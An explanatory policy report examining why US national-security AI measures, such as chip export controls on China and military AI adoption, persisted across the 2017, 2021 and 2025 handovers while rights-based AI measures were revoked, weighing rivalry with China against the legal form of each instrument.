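# Why national-security AI policies persist across US administrations while rights-based ones are reversed

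## Which AI policies were kept and which were reversed, 2017 to 2026

Congress has passed few laws on artificial intelligence, so presidents and their agencies have set most of the federal rules on how agencies use AI, what developers must tell the government and which chips American firms may sell abroad. Each new president can revisit those rules. The presidency has changed hands three times since AI became a subject of federal policy: from Barack Obama to Donald Trump in January 2017, from Trump to Joe Biden in January 2021, and from Biden back to Trump in January 2025.

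On his first day in office in 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI, which included a federal programme against discrimination by automated systems. He largely kept the limits on selling advanced chips to China and the drive to bring AI into the armed forces. Possible explanations are that both parties worry about China, that security policies more often rest on acts of Congress, that contractors and agencies gain from these policies and defend them, and that talk of AI ethics had become a sign of belonging to one party. There were exceptions to this pattern, as Trump also loosened some security rules and kept some safeguards in rewritten form.

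### Three kinds of measure

A rights-based measure protects people from discrimination, surveillance or unfair decisions made with AI. A national-security measure keeps AI capability from rivals or builds it in the US military and intelligence agencies. A frontier-safety measure aims to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI models, for instance through testing before release or reports to the government. Much AI policy, such as research grants, visas for engineers and permits for data centres, fits none of these categories.

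Single documents often mix them. Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023), issued on 30 October 2023, contained all three. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, count more than 100 specific actions in it for over 50 federal bodies. In Section 4.2, a frontier-safety measure, Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The starting threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies would report their training plans, their protection of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour.

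Section 4.8 of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required a memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI within 270 days. Section 7, on equity and civil rights, covered sentencing, predictive policing, welfare benefits, hiring, lending and tenant screening. National-security and rights-based policies overlap even within a section, since Biden wanted the memorandum to speed military adoption of AI and also set risk practices for uses that might affect people's rights or safety.

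### The instruments and who can undo them

A statute is a law that Congress passes with the president's signature or over a veto. Only Congress can repeal it, though a court can strike it down and an administration can enforce it weakly. The broadest AI statute is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as one division of the much larger annual defence bill, according to *Title 15* of the U.S. Code.

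A regulation is a binding rule that an agency writes under a power Congress has given it. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) explains that the agency must normally publish a proposal, take public comments and wait at least 30 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. Repeal normally requires the same steps. The agency must also give good reasons for the change and consider people who relied on the old rule, or a court may throw out the repeal. Congress can also overturn a regulation, by ordinary law or by a fast-track vote.

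An agency can skip public comment for "good cause". The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) treats the exceptions to the comment requirement as narrow, and cites work accusing the administration of misusing this one to deregulate faster. Congress exempted export controls from almost all of the procedure in 2018, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs them, can change a chip rule far more quickly than most agencies can change their rules. A rule that has only been proposed protects nobody, because a new administration can choose never to finalize it.

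An executive order is a president's written directive to federal agencies. It stays in force after that president leaves office, but any later president can revoke it alone. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024), by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, gives an extreme example. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed that in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009.

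National security memoranda serve a similar purpose for defence and intelligence. Presidents can rename the series (Biden's were NSMs, Trump's are NSPMs), and many of the memoranda stay secret for years. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) cautions against reading legal differences into such titles. A president can generally amend or replace any directive, whatever it is called. If Congress writes a directive's contents into a statute, no president can reverse them without a new vote in Congress.

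The two remaining instruments, memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (the White House budget office) and agency guidance, rank lower. The memoranda tell agencies how to handle management, spending and purchasing, and the office's director can rewrite them when the president asks. Agency guidance explains how an agency interprets the law or plans to use its discretion. It is generally not binding, and the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) notes that agencies can issue and withdraw it faster than regulations and with less public involvement. Much of what Biden sought on civil rights took this form, including Labor Department guidance on federal contractors' use of hiring software and housing guidance on tenant screening.

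### The handovers of 2017 and 2021

Trump inherited very little AI policy in 2017. The Obama administration had published reports and a research plan in late 2016, none of them binding on companies. The Pentagon had a 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, and the new administration left it in place.

Trump's first-term policy mostly promoted AI. A February 2019 executive order created the American AI Initiative, which covered research, worker training and technical standards. Congress later codified the initiative, according to the think tank Brookings. A December 2020 order set principles for agencies' use of AI and required them to publish inventories of those uses. The administration also restricted technology sales to Chinese companies. In 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which bars American firms from selling to a named company without a licence. In 2020 it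 added SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, and stopped licensing exports of equipment for making chips at the 10-nanometre scale and below.

Biden reversed many of Trump's policies in January 2021, but he kept both AI orders and later tightened the controls on China. In October 2022 his Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the means of making them, using the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology and which Trump's officials had used against Huawei. An August 2023 order restricted American investment in Chinese work on chips, AI and quantum technology, and in May 2024 the government revoked licences that had allowed Intel and Qualcomm to sell chips to Huawei. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts four expansions of the semiconductor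 controls by Biden's Commerce Department.

Two forecasts made from this record in 2024 both expected export controls to continue but differed on other policies. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Technology Policy* found "substantial and surprising overlap" between the two administrations and expected it to continue. It considered guidance on agencies' use of AI, and on protecting consumers from harmful AI outcomes, unlikely to cause serious friction. Brookings warned that policies based on executive authority were especially vulnerable to a change of president. It expected a second Trump administration to stay interested in extreme harms from AI but to care less about civil rights.

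Brookings was right about civil rights. The institute's precedents were real, but they came from Trump's first term, when there was no federal programme against algorithmic discrimination for him to keep or reverse, so they were weak evidence of what he would do with one.

### January 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed *Executive Order 14148*, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". It rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, according to the White House's later *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. These covered subjects from Covid testing to Arctic drilling, and Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, was one item in the list. The opening section gives Trump's reasons for the whole list and discusses diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, but does not mention AI.

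The same list of revoked orders included Order 14091, on racial equity, and Order 14074, on policing. Section 7 of Order 14110 had relied on both, so revoking them removed part of the basis for Biden's civil-rights programme for AI. Trump also directed White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as they saw fit.

Trump moved more slowly on national security memoranda. He directed the national security adviser to review all those Biden had issued and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. NSM-25, the AI memorandum of October 2024 that Order 14110 had commissioned, therefore stayed in force for more than sixteen months after he revoked the order. In June 2026, Trump rescinded NSM-25 and replaced it with another memorandum, NSPM-11, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive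 on AI* (2026).

The White House issued *Executive Order 14179* (2025), "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", three days after the mass revocation. In Section 1, Trump declares that the country must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Section 2 commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, a competitive economy and national security. Section 3 takes its definition of AI from the US Code, as Biden had done. Section 4 gives three presidential advisers (for science and technology, for AI and crypto, and for national security) 180 days to produce an action plan.

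Section 5, the operative part, required those three advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under Order 14110 and identify any that conflicted, or might conflict, with the new policy or stood in its way. Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to, as far as the law allowed. If they couldn't do so immediately, they were to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The budget director had 60 days to revise M-24-10 and M-24-18, Biden's memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. Section 6 contains standard closing language that preserves agencies' legal powers, keeps the order within existing law and funding, and prevents anyone from suing to enforce it.

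In Order 14179, Trump told officials to judge actions by a single test, whether they help or hinder American dominance in AI. The order does not single out civil-rights safeguards for removal or exempt security measures. A programme to put AI into the armed forces passes the test almost by definition, while a bias audit passes only if the official applying the test believes that audits make American AI stronger.

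Accounts differ on which order revoked Biden's Order 14110, partly because Trump's own statements differ. Order 14179 mentions revoking existing AI policies, and in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) Trump credited that order with ending Biden's approach. The notes in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* name Order 14148 instead, as does Trump's letter to Congress of 17 March 2025, printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Trump sent that letter under the emergency-powers statutes. Biden had invoked emergency economic powers for one part of Order 14110, a planned requirement that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

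Neither January order repealed the chip controls. Early in the new term, Siddiqui and colleagues saw signs that Trump meant to simplify the controls, but none that he meant to abolish them. They listed export controls among the largest areas of continuity across the three administrations, along with American engagement in setting technical standards and a limited willingness to negotiate with Beijing.

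### Formal and substantive survival

Revoking an order does not undo what agencies have already done under it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* judged in January 2025 that the repeal of Order 14110 had little effect of its own, because agencies had essentially finished their tasks, and that the real changes would come from the review. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, from the AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that finished products, such as a federal guide to the risks of generative AI, would probably survive, but that guidelines, continuing programmes and regulations were at greater risk.

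What happened to company reporting fits this finer distinction. BIS proposed a rule on frontier models in September 2024, but the administration left office before finalizing it or the January 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers. Once the order was repealed, no order or final rule imposed either reporting duty. Brookings had predicted that losing these reports would be the most significant effect of a repeal.

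Formal and substantive survival are therefore separate questions. A policy survives formally if its legal instrument has not been revoked or replaced, and substantively if its duty or restriction still applies in practice, even under a different instrument.

An order's legal status does not always show whether its policies were kept. Biden's cybersecurity order of January 2025, Order 14144, remained in force after Trump amended it that June, but the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025) describes the amending order as an attempt to pass responsibilities to industry or drop them. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI data centres, Order 14141, in July 2025, but did so with an order of his own to speed up their construction, including on federal land. The new order dropped the clean-energy requirement, which the Cato Institute, a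 libertarian think tank, had identified as a likely point of conflict.

| Measure | Instrument | Kind | Formal survival | Substantive survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls on China, from 2020 | Regulation | Security | Yes, with amendments | Largely, with some loosening |
| Limits on investment in Chinese technology, 2023 | Executive order | Security | Yes | Yes |
| NSM-25 on military and intelligence AI, 2024 | National security memorandum | Security, with rights safeguards | No | Adoption yes; safeguards disputed |
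| Reports on foreign cloud customers, 2023 | Executive order, proposed regulation | Security | No | No |
| Principles for agencies' own AI, 2020 | Executive order | Partly rights-based | Yes | In part |
| Racial-equity orders 13985 and 14091 | Executive orders | Rights-based | No | No |
| Civil-rights tasks in Order 14110, 2023 | Executive order, guidance | Rights-based | No | Little, though older statutes remain |
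| M-24-10 and M-24-18, 2024 | Budget-office memoranda | Largely rights-based | No | In part, in the 2025 replacements |
| Reports on frontier models, 2023 | Executive order, proposed regulation | Frontier safety | No | No; voluntary access since June 2026 |
| AI Safety Institute, 2023 | Agency office | Frontier safety | Yes, under a new name | In part |
| American AI Initiative, 2019 | Executive order, then statute | None of the three | Yes | Yes |
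| Order 14141 on data centres, 2025 | Executive order | None of the three | No | In part |

Some of these scores are judgements that others would dispute. The privacy group EPIC argues that the replacement for NSM-25 only pays lip service to civil liberties, while the White House describes NSM-25 itself as a burden of "ideological mandates". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reads Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models as a marked change from his hands-off approach, but the order only invites companies to give early access to their models, and they may decline.

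The column for formal survival does not divide neatly by subject, since two of the four security measures did not survive. Of the five measures that did, three began under Trump. Authorship is therefore a separate possible explanation, because a president has little reason to revoke his own policy. The other two are Biden's investment order and the AI Safety Institute, the federal testing body renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. As Americans for Responsible Innovation points out, the Commerce Department had created the institute under its existing powers, so the end of Order 14110 did not abolish it.

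### What a single handover can show

Only in the 2025 handover did rights-based AI measures pass to a president hostile to them. There were none to reverse in 2017, and in 2021 Biden did not object to the modest safeguards in Trump's order of December 2020. The 78 revocations of 20 January 2025 count as a single observation because one president made them all at once. The record can't rule out that another Republican would have kept some of what he revoked.

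The evidence on security measures has a similar gap, because neither handover gave the chip controls to a president who had campaigned against them. Biden wanted tighter controls on China than he inherited, and his successor, Trump, had started them. Trump's later wish to loosen the controls is the closest available test of whether they would survive a president who opposed them.

The two kinds of measure also differ in many ways besides subject. Most national-security measures have a basis in statute, contractors who earn money from them, officials whose careers depend on them, and a justification in competition with China. Biden's rights-based measures rested on orders, memoranda and guidance, and used the language of equity, which Trump had promised to eliminate. Every explanation therefore predicts the same outcome in a typical case, so adding more typical cases cannot distinguish between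 the explanations.

Policies that had some kinds of support but lacked others can help show which kinds matter. Biden's investment order was helped by rivalry with China but had no more legal protection against a new president than Order 14110, and Trump left it off his list of orders to revoke. The cloud-customer proposal was also a security measure, but it stalled before it became a final rule, so a security purpose was not enough to get it finished. The chip controls are supported by both a statute and the rivalry with China, but opposed by a wealthy industry that wants to sell chips. The statutes against discrimination in housing and lending are as hard to repeal as any others, but the Trump administration dislikes how Biden used them. The AI Safety Institute had no statute of its own, but more than 45 companies, universities and other groups, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir,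 had asked Congress to give it one.

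## The explanation from rivalry with China

Most members of Congress in both parties describe AI as a contest with China. According to the rivalry explanation, a president who weakens a measure aimed at China is therefore criticized by the other party and by hawks in his own, while one who drops a rights-based measure is criticized mainly by people who already oppose him. This gave Biden and Trump good reason to keep each other's controls on China.

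Supporters of the controls in both parties describe the danger in similar terms. In January 2026 the House debated a bill to let the Commerce Department require licences when foreign users rent controlled chips over the internet. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, asked whether Americans wanted to be "subservient to the Chinese Communist Party", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, praised Biden's controls and accused Trump of "auctioning off our chips to the highest bidder". When Xi Jinping visited Washington that September, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said "Trump is handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

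These attacks are good evidence for the explanation, because Democrats were criticising a Republican president for being too soft on China. Trump faced no comparable pressure from his own party over bias audits and civil-rights guidance.

### How the consensus formed

Trump's National Security Strategy of December 2017 described China and Russia as challengers to American power. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, the strategy also listed AI, encryption, gene editing and advanced computing among the technologies in which the country had to keep its lead. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defence bill for fiscal 2019. Leaders of both parties appointed most of its fifteen members, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it.

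The commission delivered its final report in March 2021, weeks after Biden took office. It warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade and urged the government to stay at least two generations ahead in chipmaking. It also asked for stronger protection of privacy, civil liberties and civil rights where the government used AI, because it said democracies needed to offer a better model than Beijing's. The commission thus used rivalry with China to argue for some rights-based measures, so the rivalry alone did not require a later president to treat those measures as a handicap.

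In January 2023 the House voted 365–65 to set up a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. All 65 opponents were Democrats, but more than twice as many Democrats voted in favour. In 2024, under Biden, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill to make it easier for a president to restrict exports of AI models. Two Republican committee chairmen and two Democrats had introduced it. Inside U.S. Trade's *House Foreign Affairs Committee advances bill to facilitate export curbs* describes the support as overwhelming and bipartisan.

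By 2026 the select committee had shifted its focus from chips to AI models. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, and Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, published the results of a joint inquiry on 20 November. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced an investigation into how American companies came to use Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in their products. The companies included Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

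In the report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen compare Chinese AI models to Huawei's network equipment. The House Intelligence Committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product. They want the government to help build an American alternative, find out where Chinese models are running, and penalise developers that copy the abilities of American models.

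Both chairmen are Republicans, so their report is better evidence of how far the rivalry argument has spread among Republican committee chairs than of agreement between the parties. Their findings also suggest that the argument has limited influence outside Congress. The chairmen concluded that companies chose the Chinese models because the models were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and because no American open-weight model competed at the same price and performance. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, saw no problem with this and said that excellent open-source models "should be used", according to CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026).

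Some of the harms that lawmakers raise against China resemble those that rights-based measures address at home. In the January debate Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, said the bill could stop rented chips from being used in ways that undermine human rights, including for spyware and biometric identification. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the two committees objected in an April 2026 letter to Airbnb that Chinese models censor and manipulate information. Republicans thus paid attention to surveillance and skewed outputs when they suspected Beijing was responsible. This fits the rivalry explanation, but rules against Chinese surveillance also differ from rights-based measures in that they place no duties on American police forces, landlords or employers.

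### What the votes measure

The case for a consensus leans heavily on lopsided votes, and those votes asked different things of the members who cast them.

| Bill | Vote in 2026 | What it would do to the president's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Full House, January: 369–22 | Add a power that he may use or ignore |
| China AI Power Report Act | House Foreign Affairs, January: 47–0 | Require a report |
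| AI OVERWATCH Act | House Foreign Affairs, January: 42–2 | Ban some chip sales and let Congress review others |
| Chip-tracking bill | House Foreign Affairs, March: 42–0 | Require location tracking on exported chips |

The Remote Access Security Act had the widest support. Democrats voted for it 202–0 and Republicans 167–22, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 12, 2026* (2026). But the bill allows, and does not require, the Commerce Department to regulate remote access. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed, but the bill specifies that this duty gives them no veto. Huizenga recommended it as flexibility for "all administrations". A Republican could vote yes without reducing Trump's powers, so the vote is weak evidence of what Republicans would do if he relaxed the controls.

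The AI OVERWATCH Act is a harder test of this explanation because it would limit Trump's control over chip exports. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes the January version, which would forbid sales of the most powerful chips to China and other adversaries. For the next most powerful chips, the government would have to notify Congress 30 days before approving a licence, and Congress could pass a resolution in that time to block the sale. The bill would also cancel licences already granted. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, publicly agreed with a post that called it an assault on presidential authority, and about a dozen conservative influencers attacked it within two days in strikingly similar language.

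The committee approved the bill anyway. Only two members, the Republicans Rich McCormick and Andy Barr, voted no, and a third Republican, Darrell Issa, voted "present", according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). Democrats supported it after the committee added a two-year ban on sales, as the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026) notes. The vote is the best single piece of evidence that a president who loosens a security measure faces opposition from his own party.

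Republicans did limit the conflict with Trump. The bill's author, the committee chairman Brian Mast, avoided presenting it as a rebuke. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) says that the bill writes into law the security conditions in Trump's own rule on chip sales. At a hearing that month, Mast warned that China would probably overtake the United States if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely, but he defended the conditions in Trump's rule when Democrats attacked it, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*. He directed his anger at Nvidia. Members of a president's party can legislate against his policy without attacking him personally, and a president may tolerate that.

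Bills that pass committee also take a long time to become law, if they ever do. The Senate had already passed another limit on chip exports, the GAIN AI Act, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's next defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that the act was one of three export-control measures aimed at China that lawmakers added to the bill that summer. The defence bill then stalled until after the November elections.

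On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and reports that the ban on top-end chips would last 18 months or more. Congress had not enacted the ban by 4 December. The Foreign Policy Research Institute had warned in 2024 that disputes over unrelated matters could delay technology policies that both parties wanted. Trump's policy of allowing some sales remained lawful for more than ten months after the 42–2 vote.

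### Do presidents have a freer hand abroad?

In his 1966 essay *The Two Presidencies*, Aaron Wildavsky argued that US presidents have much more power over defence and foreign policy than over domestic affairs. Between 1948 and 1964, Congress approved about 70 per cent of presidents' proposals on defence and foreign policy, but only about 40 per cent of their domestic ones. Wildavsky thought presidents did better in foreign policy because they knew more than Congress about events abroad, often had to act fast, and faced opposition from fewer organised interests.

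Later tests weakened the finding that presidents have more success with Congress in foreign policy than in domestic policy. Lance LeLoup and Steven Shull (1979) repeated the comparison for 1965 to 1975, after Vietnam had divided Congress, and found a gap of only about nine percentage points. Richard Fleisher and Jon Bond (1988) found the advantage only under Republican presidents, who could draw on Democratic votes for their foreign policy. In 2000 they and two colleagues reported that even this Republican advantage had faded as foreign policy became more partisan. Brandice Canes-Wrone, William Howell and David Lewis (2008) looked instead at budgets and the design of new agencies, and found that presidents still got more of what they wanted in foreign affairs.

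Wildavsky's thesis and the rivalry explanation both treat security as a special field, but the thesis concerns how easily a president gets his way. A president who gets his way can loosen controls as easily as tighten them, so the thesis does not support the rivalry explanation. It accounts equally well for Biden's broad chip controls in 2022, which he imposed without a new statute, and Trump's decision to permit sales that many in Congress opposed. It does not explain why a policy would outlast the president who wanted it.

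The review process in the AI OVERWATCH Act copies one that Congress has used for arms exports since the 1970s, and the record on those sales shows how strong a president's position can be. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block arms sales, but Khawam notes that none has ultimately stopped a sale, because Congress would normally need enough votes to override a veto. Review can still embarrass a president, and lawmakers often win changes before the formal notice arrives. But the bill's flat ban on the best chips would do far more than its review process to bind a president who disagrees with Congress.

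### Agreeing on the rival, disagreeing on the means

The main objection to the rivalry explanation is that people who want to beat China can support opposite policies. Sacks argued that the United States was better off with Chinese AI running on American chips. On this view, strict controls give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market and the revenue to improve their products. Sales earn money for American firms and keep China dependent on a supplier that Washington can cut off. Some Republicans at the January hearing made a similar case for selling China a powerful second-tier chip while withholding the best.

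Opponents answer that China is held back mainly by its shortage of advanced chips. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, calls the shortage the central bottleneck and told the House hearing that it would be very difficult, if not impossible, to keep the chips from military use. Khawam calculates that the terms Trump set in January 2026 would have let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-class chips, about twice as many as its own factories were expected to make that year.

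Neither the surge in chip sales that critics feared nor the dependence that Sacks wanted materialised in the spring of 2026. Chinese officials told technology companies to avoid the chips unless they really needed them, and in the second quarter Nvidia drew less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue from H200 sales in China. Some analysts interpreted Beijing's reluctance as a bargaining tactic to obtain better chips. If they are right, low sales do not show that China can do without American technology, but the sales figures are still evidence that Beijing can affect whether a strategy of dependence works.

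This disagreement limits what the rivalry explanation can predict. It can explain why no recent president has called China's progress in AI harmless, but it doesn't predict whether a president will ban chip sales or allow them, since Trump defended both choices as ways to win. His officials still presented a looser policy as a tough one. When Schumer accused Trump of giving technology away, a White House spokesman replied that the administration had built "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". Rivalry seems to constrain what presidents say about China more than what they allow companies to sell.

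Rivalry with China also gave Trump a reason to cut rights-based measures, because he could say they slowed American companies down. The 2021 commission had used the same rivalry to argue for safeguards. Something other than rivalry must explain why Republicans stopped finding the commission's argument persuasive.

### What voters want

Voters are more divided over China than the votes in Congress suggest. In a Pew Research Center survey in 2024, 59 per cent of Republicans called China an enemy, against 28 per cent of Democrats. A year later, the share of all adults who said so had fallen from 42 to 33 per cent. A president who eased up on China might not have faced strong opposition from voters in both parties.

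The parties are closer together on rules for AI. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank Schmidt founded after the commission closed, 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Pew found the same year that 64 per cent of Democrats and 55 per cent of Republicans worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. In the Pew survey, 55 per cent of all adults were highly concerned about biased decisions by AI.

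This polling is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the rivalry explanation. If broad agreement among voters protected a policy, AI regulation should have been at least as likely to survive as chip controls, and Trump should have lost support for repealing Biden's order. One reply is that few people choose a candidate based on AI policy, so a president can ignore what they tell pollsters. Another is that the poll questions were general. A Republican who wants rules on safety and data may still dislike a federal programme against algorithmic discrimination, especially one that Biden tied to racial equity. Both replies are plausible, and both make public opinion a less likely explanation. The consensus that might protect security measures is among the legislators and officials who make China policy and are held accountable for it.

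### The talks of September and November 2026

Despite US hostility to China, presidents have negotiated with it about AI. Siddiqui and colleagues recount that under Biden the two governments held talks in Geneva and agreed to keep AI from controlling decisions on nuclear weapons. Biden tightened the chip controls in the same years.

Trump took this further in 2026. After Xi's visit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in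 military decisions made with AI.

A president can evidently treat China as a rival and still seek its help against shared dangers. So far the talks have not softened Congress's position on China. Senate Democrats used the September visit to demand votes on the chip bills, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, said Congress should set export policy by law so that nobody could bargain it away. Scott endorsed the bills within weeks of the Shenzhen meeting. If they pass, Trump will have less to offer Beijing on chips, but an understanding about military AI would require no concessions from him on export policy.

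The rivalry does little to protect those understandings. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. A later president could therefore abandon it without revoking anything.

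## The explanation from legal form: statutes, executive orders and how often orders are revoked

According to the explanation from legal form, Trump reversed the policies he could end with a signature and kept the ones Congress had written into law. Unlike the rivalry explanation, this one does not depend on what politicians think about China. The chip controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and Congress has put duties to develop military AI into its annual defence acts. Biden's civil-rights programme for AI consisted mainly of orders, memoranda and guidance. On this view, a federal law against biased hiring software would probably have survived Trump's return to office in January 2025, and chip controls based only on a presidential order might not have.

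Trump's second term broadly fits this explanation. Within a year, he revoked 104 of Biden's 162 executive orders, or 64 per cent, according to The Washington Times (2026). The newspaper also noted that two of Biden's largest statutes stayed intact over that year, the infrastructure law and the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories in the United States. The CHIPS Act is the better evidence, because Trump asked Congress to get rid of it in March 2025 and Congress did not. His administration changed the programme in other ways, such as turning grants promised to Intel into a government shareholding, but he could not revoke the law himself as he had the orders.

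### What the export-control statute protects

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018 as part of the defence act for fiscal 2019. It gives the president broad power over exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and unlike earlier export statutes it has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). It also requires the president to run a process to identify emerging technologies that need controls, and to review licence requirements for countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

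None of these duties requires a ban on selling AI chips. BIS used the general power in 2022 to decide which chips to restrict, and it can use the same power to restrict fewer. The statute therefore protects the president's authority to control exports much better than it protects any particular control. The Congressional Research Service (2020) found that BIS had removed licence requirements for much of the technology trade with China over the years, as the technologies became widely available and American companies pressed for access to the market.

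The procedure also makes export controls easier to change. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts them from the general law on rulemaking, including its public comment requirement, and from the provisions that let people challenge an agency's decisions in court. The president must tell two congressional committees in advance about any amendment to the export regulations and explain the reasons for it, but the section does not give the committees a vote.

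Part of this exemption is much older than the 2018 act. The National Academies pointed out that the Export Administration Act of 1979 already shielded the Commerce Department from ordinary judicial review, which no other major export-control statute did. Companies can still argue that the department acted entirely outside its powers, but that is much harder to prove. Federal Express made that argument and lost in 2022.

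The exemption lets BIS issue controls very quickly. It released the first big package of chip controls on 7 October 2022, some parts took effect the same day, and the whole package was in force within two weeks. A later administration can withdraw controls just as quickly. So if ease of repeal decided which policies survived, the chip controls should have been less likely to survive than any finished civil-rights regulation. Biden's AI programme had very few finished regulations to compare them with.

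### Seventeen years without a standing statute

Export controls have also survived without a statute of their own. The 1979 act expired in 2001, and Congress did not replace it until 2018. Until then, George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Trump kept the regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* describes how executive orders and yearly emergency notices took the old statute's place.

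The emergency law is itself a statute, so the controls always had some basis in an act of Congress. But an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, so any of the three presidents could have ended the system by doing nothing. All three renewed it, through two changes of party. When Congress later gave the system a permanent basis in a new act, it included a saving clause, now in the U.S. Code, that kept existing export rules in force until officials changed them under that act.

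Military AI has a similar history. The Pentagon set up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center by internal memo in June 2018. Two months later, in the same defence act that contained the export-control statute, Congress told the defence secretary to coordinate AI development across the department and to put a senior official in charge of it. In December 2021 the deputy defence secretary created the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, also by memo, and it absorbed the centre. Congress requires the department to do this work and funds it each year, but leaves the department fairly free to reorganise the offices that do it.

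Congress passes a defence act every year and uses it for much more than military budgets, as White & Case's *NDAA for FY 2026 and the impending changes* observes. If a security measure is left out of one year's bill, its sponsors can try again in the next. Sponsors of a rights-based measure have no annual bill that suits it so well. This may explain some of the difference in legal form between the two kinds of measure, and that part would exist even if both had equal support in Congress.

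### Which orders presidents revoke

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017), a study unrelated to AI, examined revocations of executive orders between 1937 and 2013. It used survival analysis, which estimates how the risk of an event changes over time, to test fixed features of each order and changes in the politics around it. Presidents were less likely to revoke orders on foreign policy, orders based on a recent statute, and orders signed when the president and Congress were at odds.

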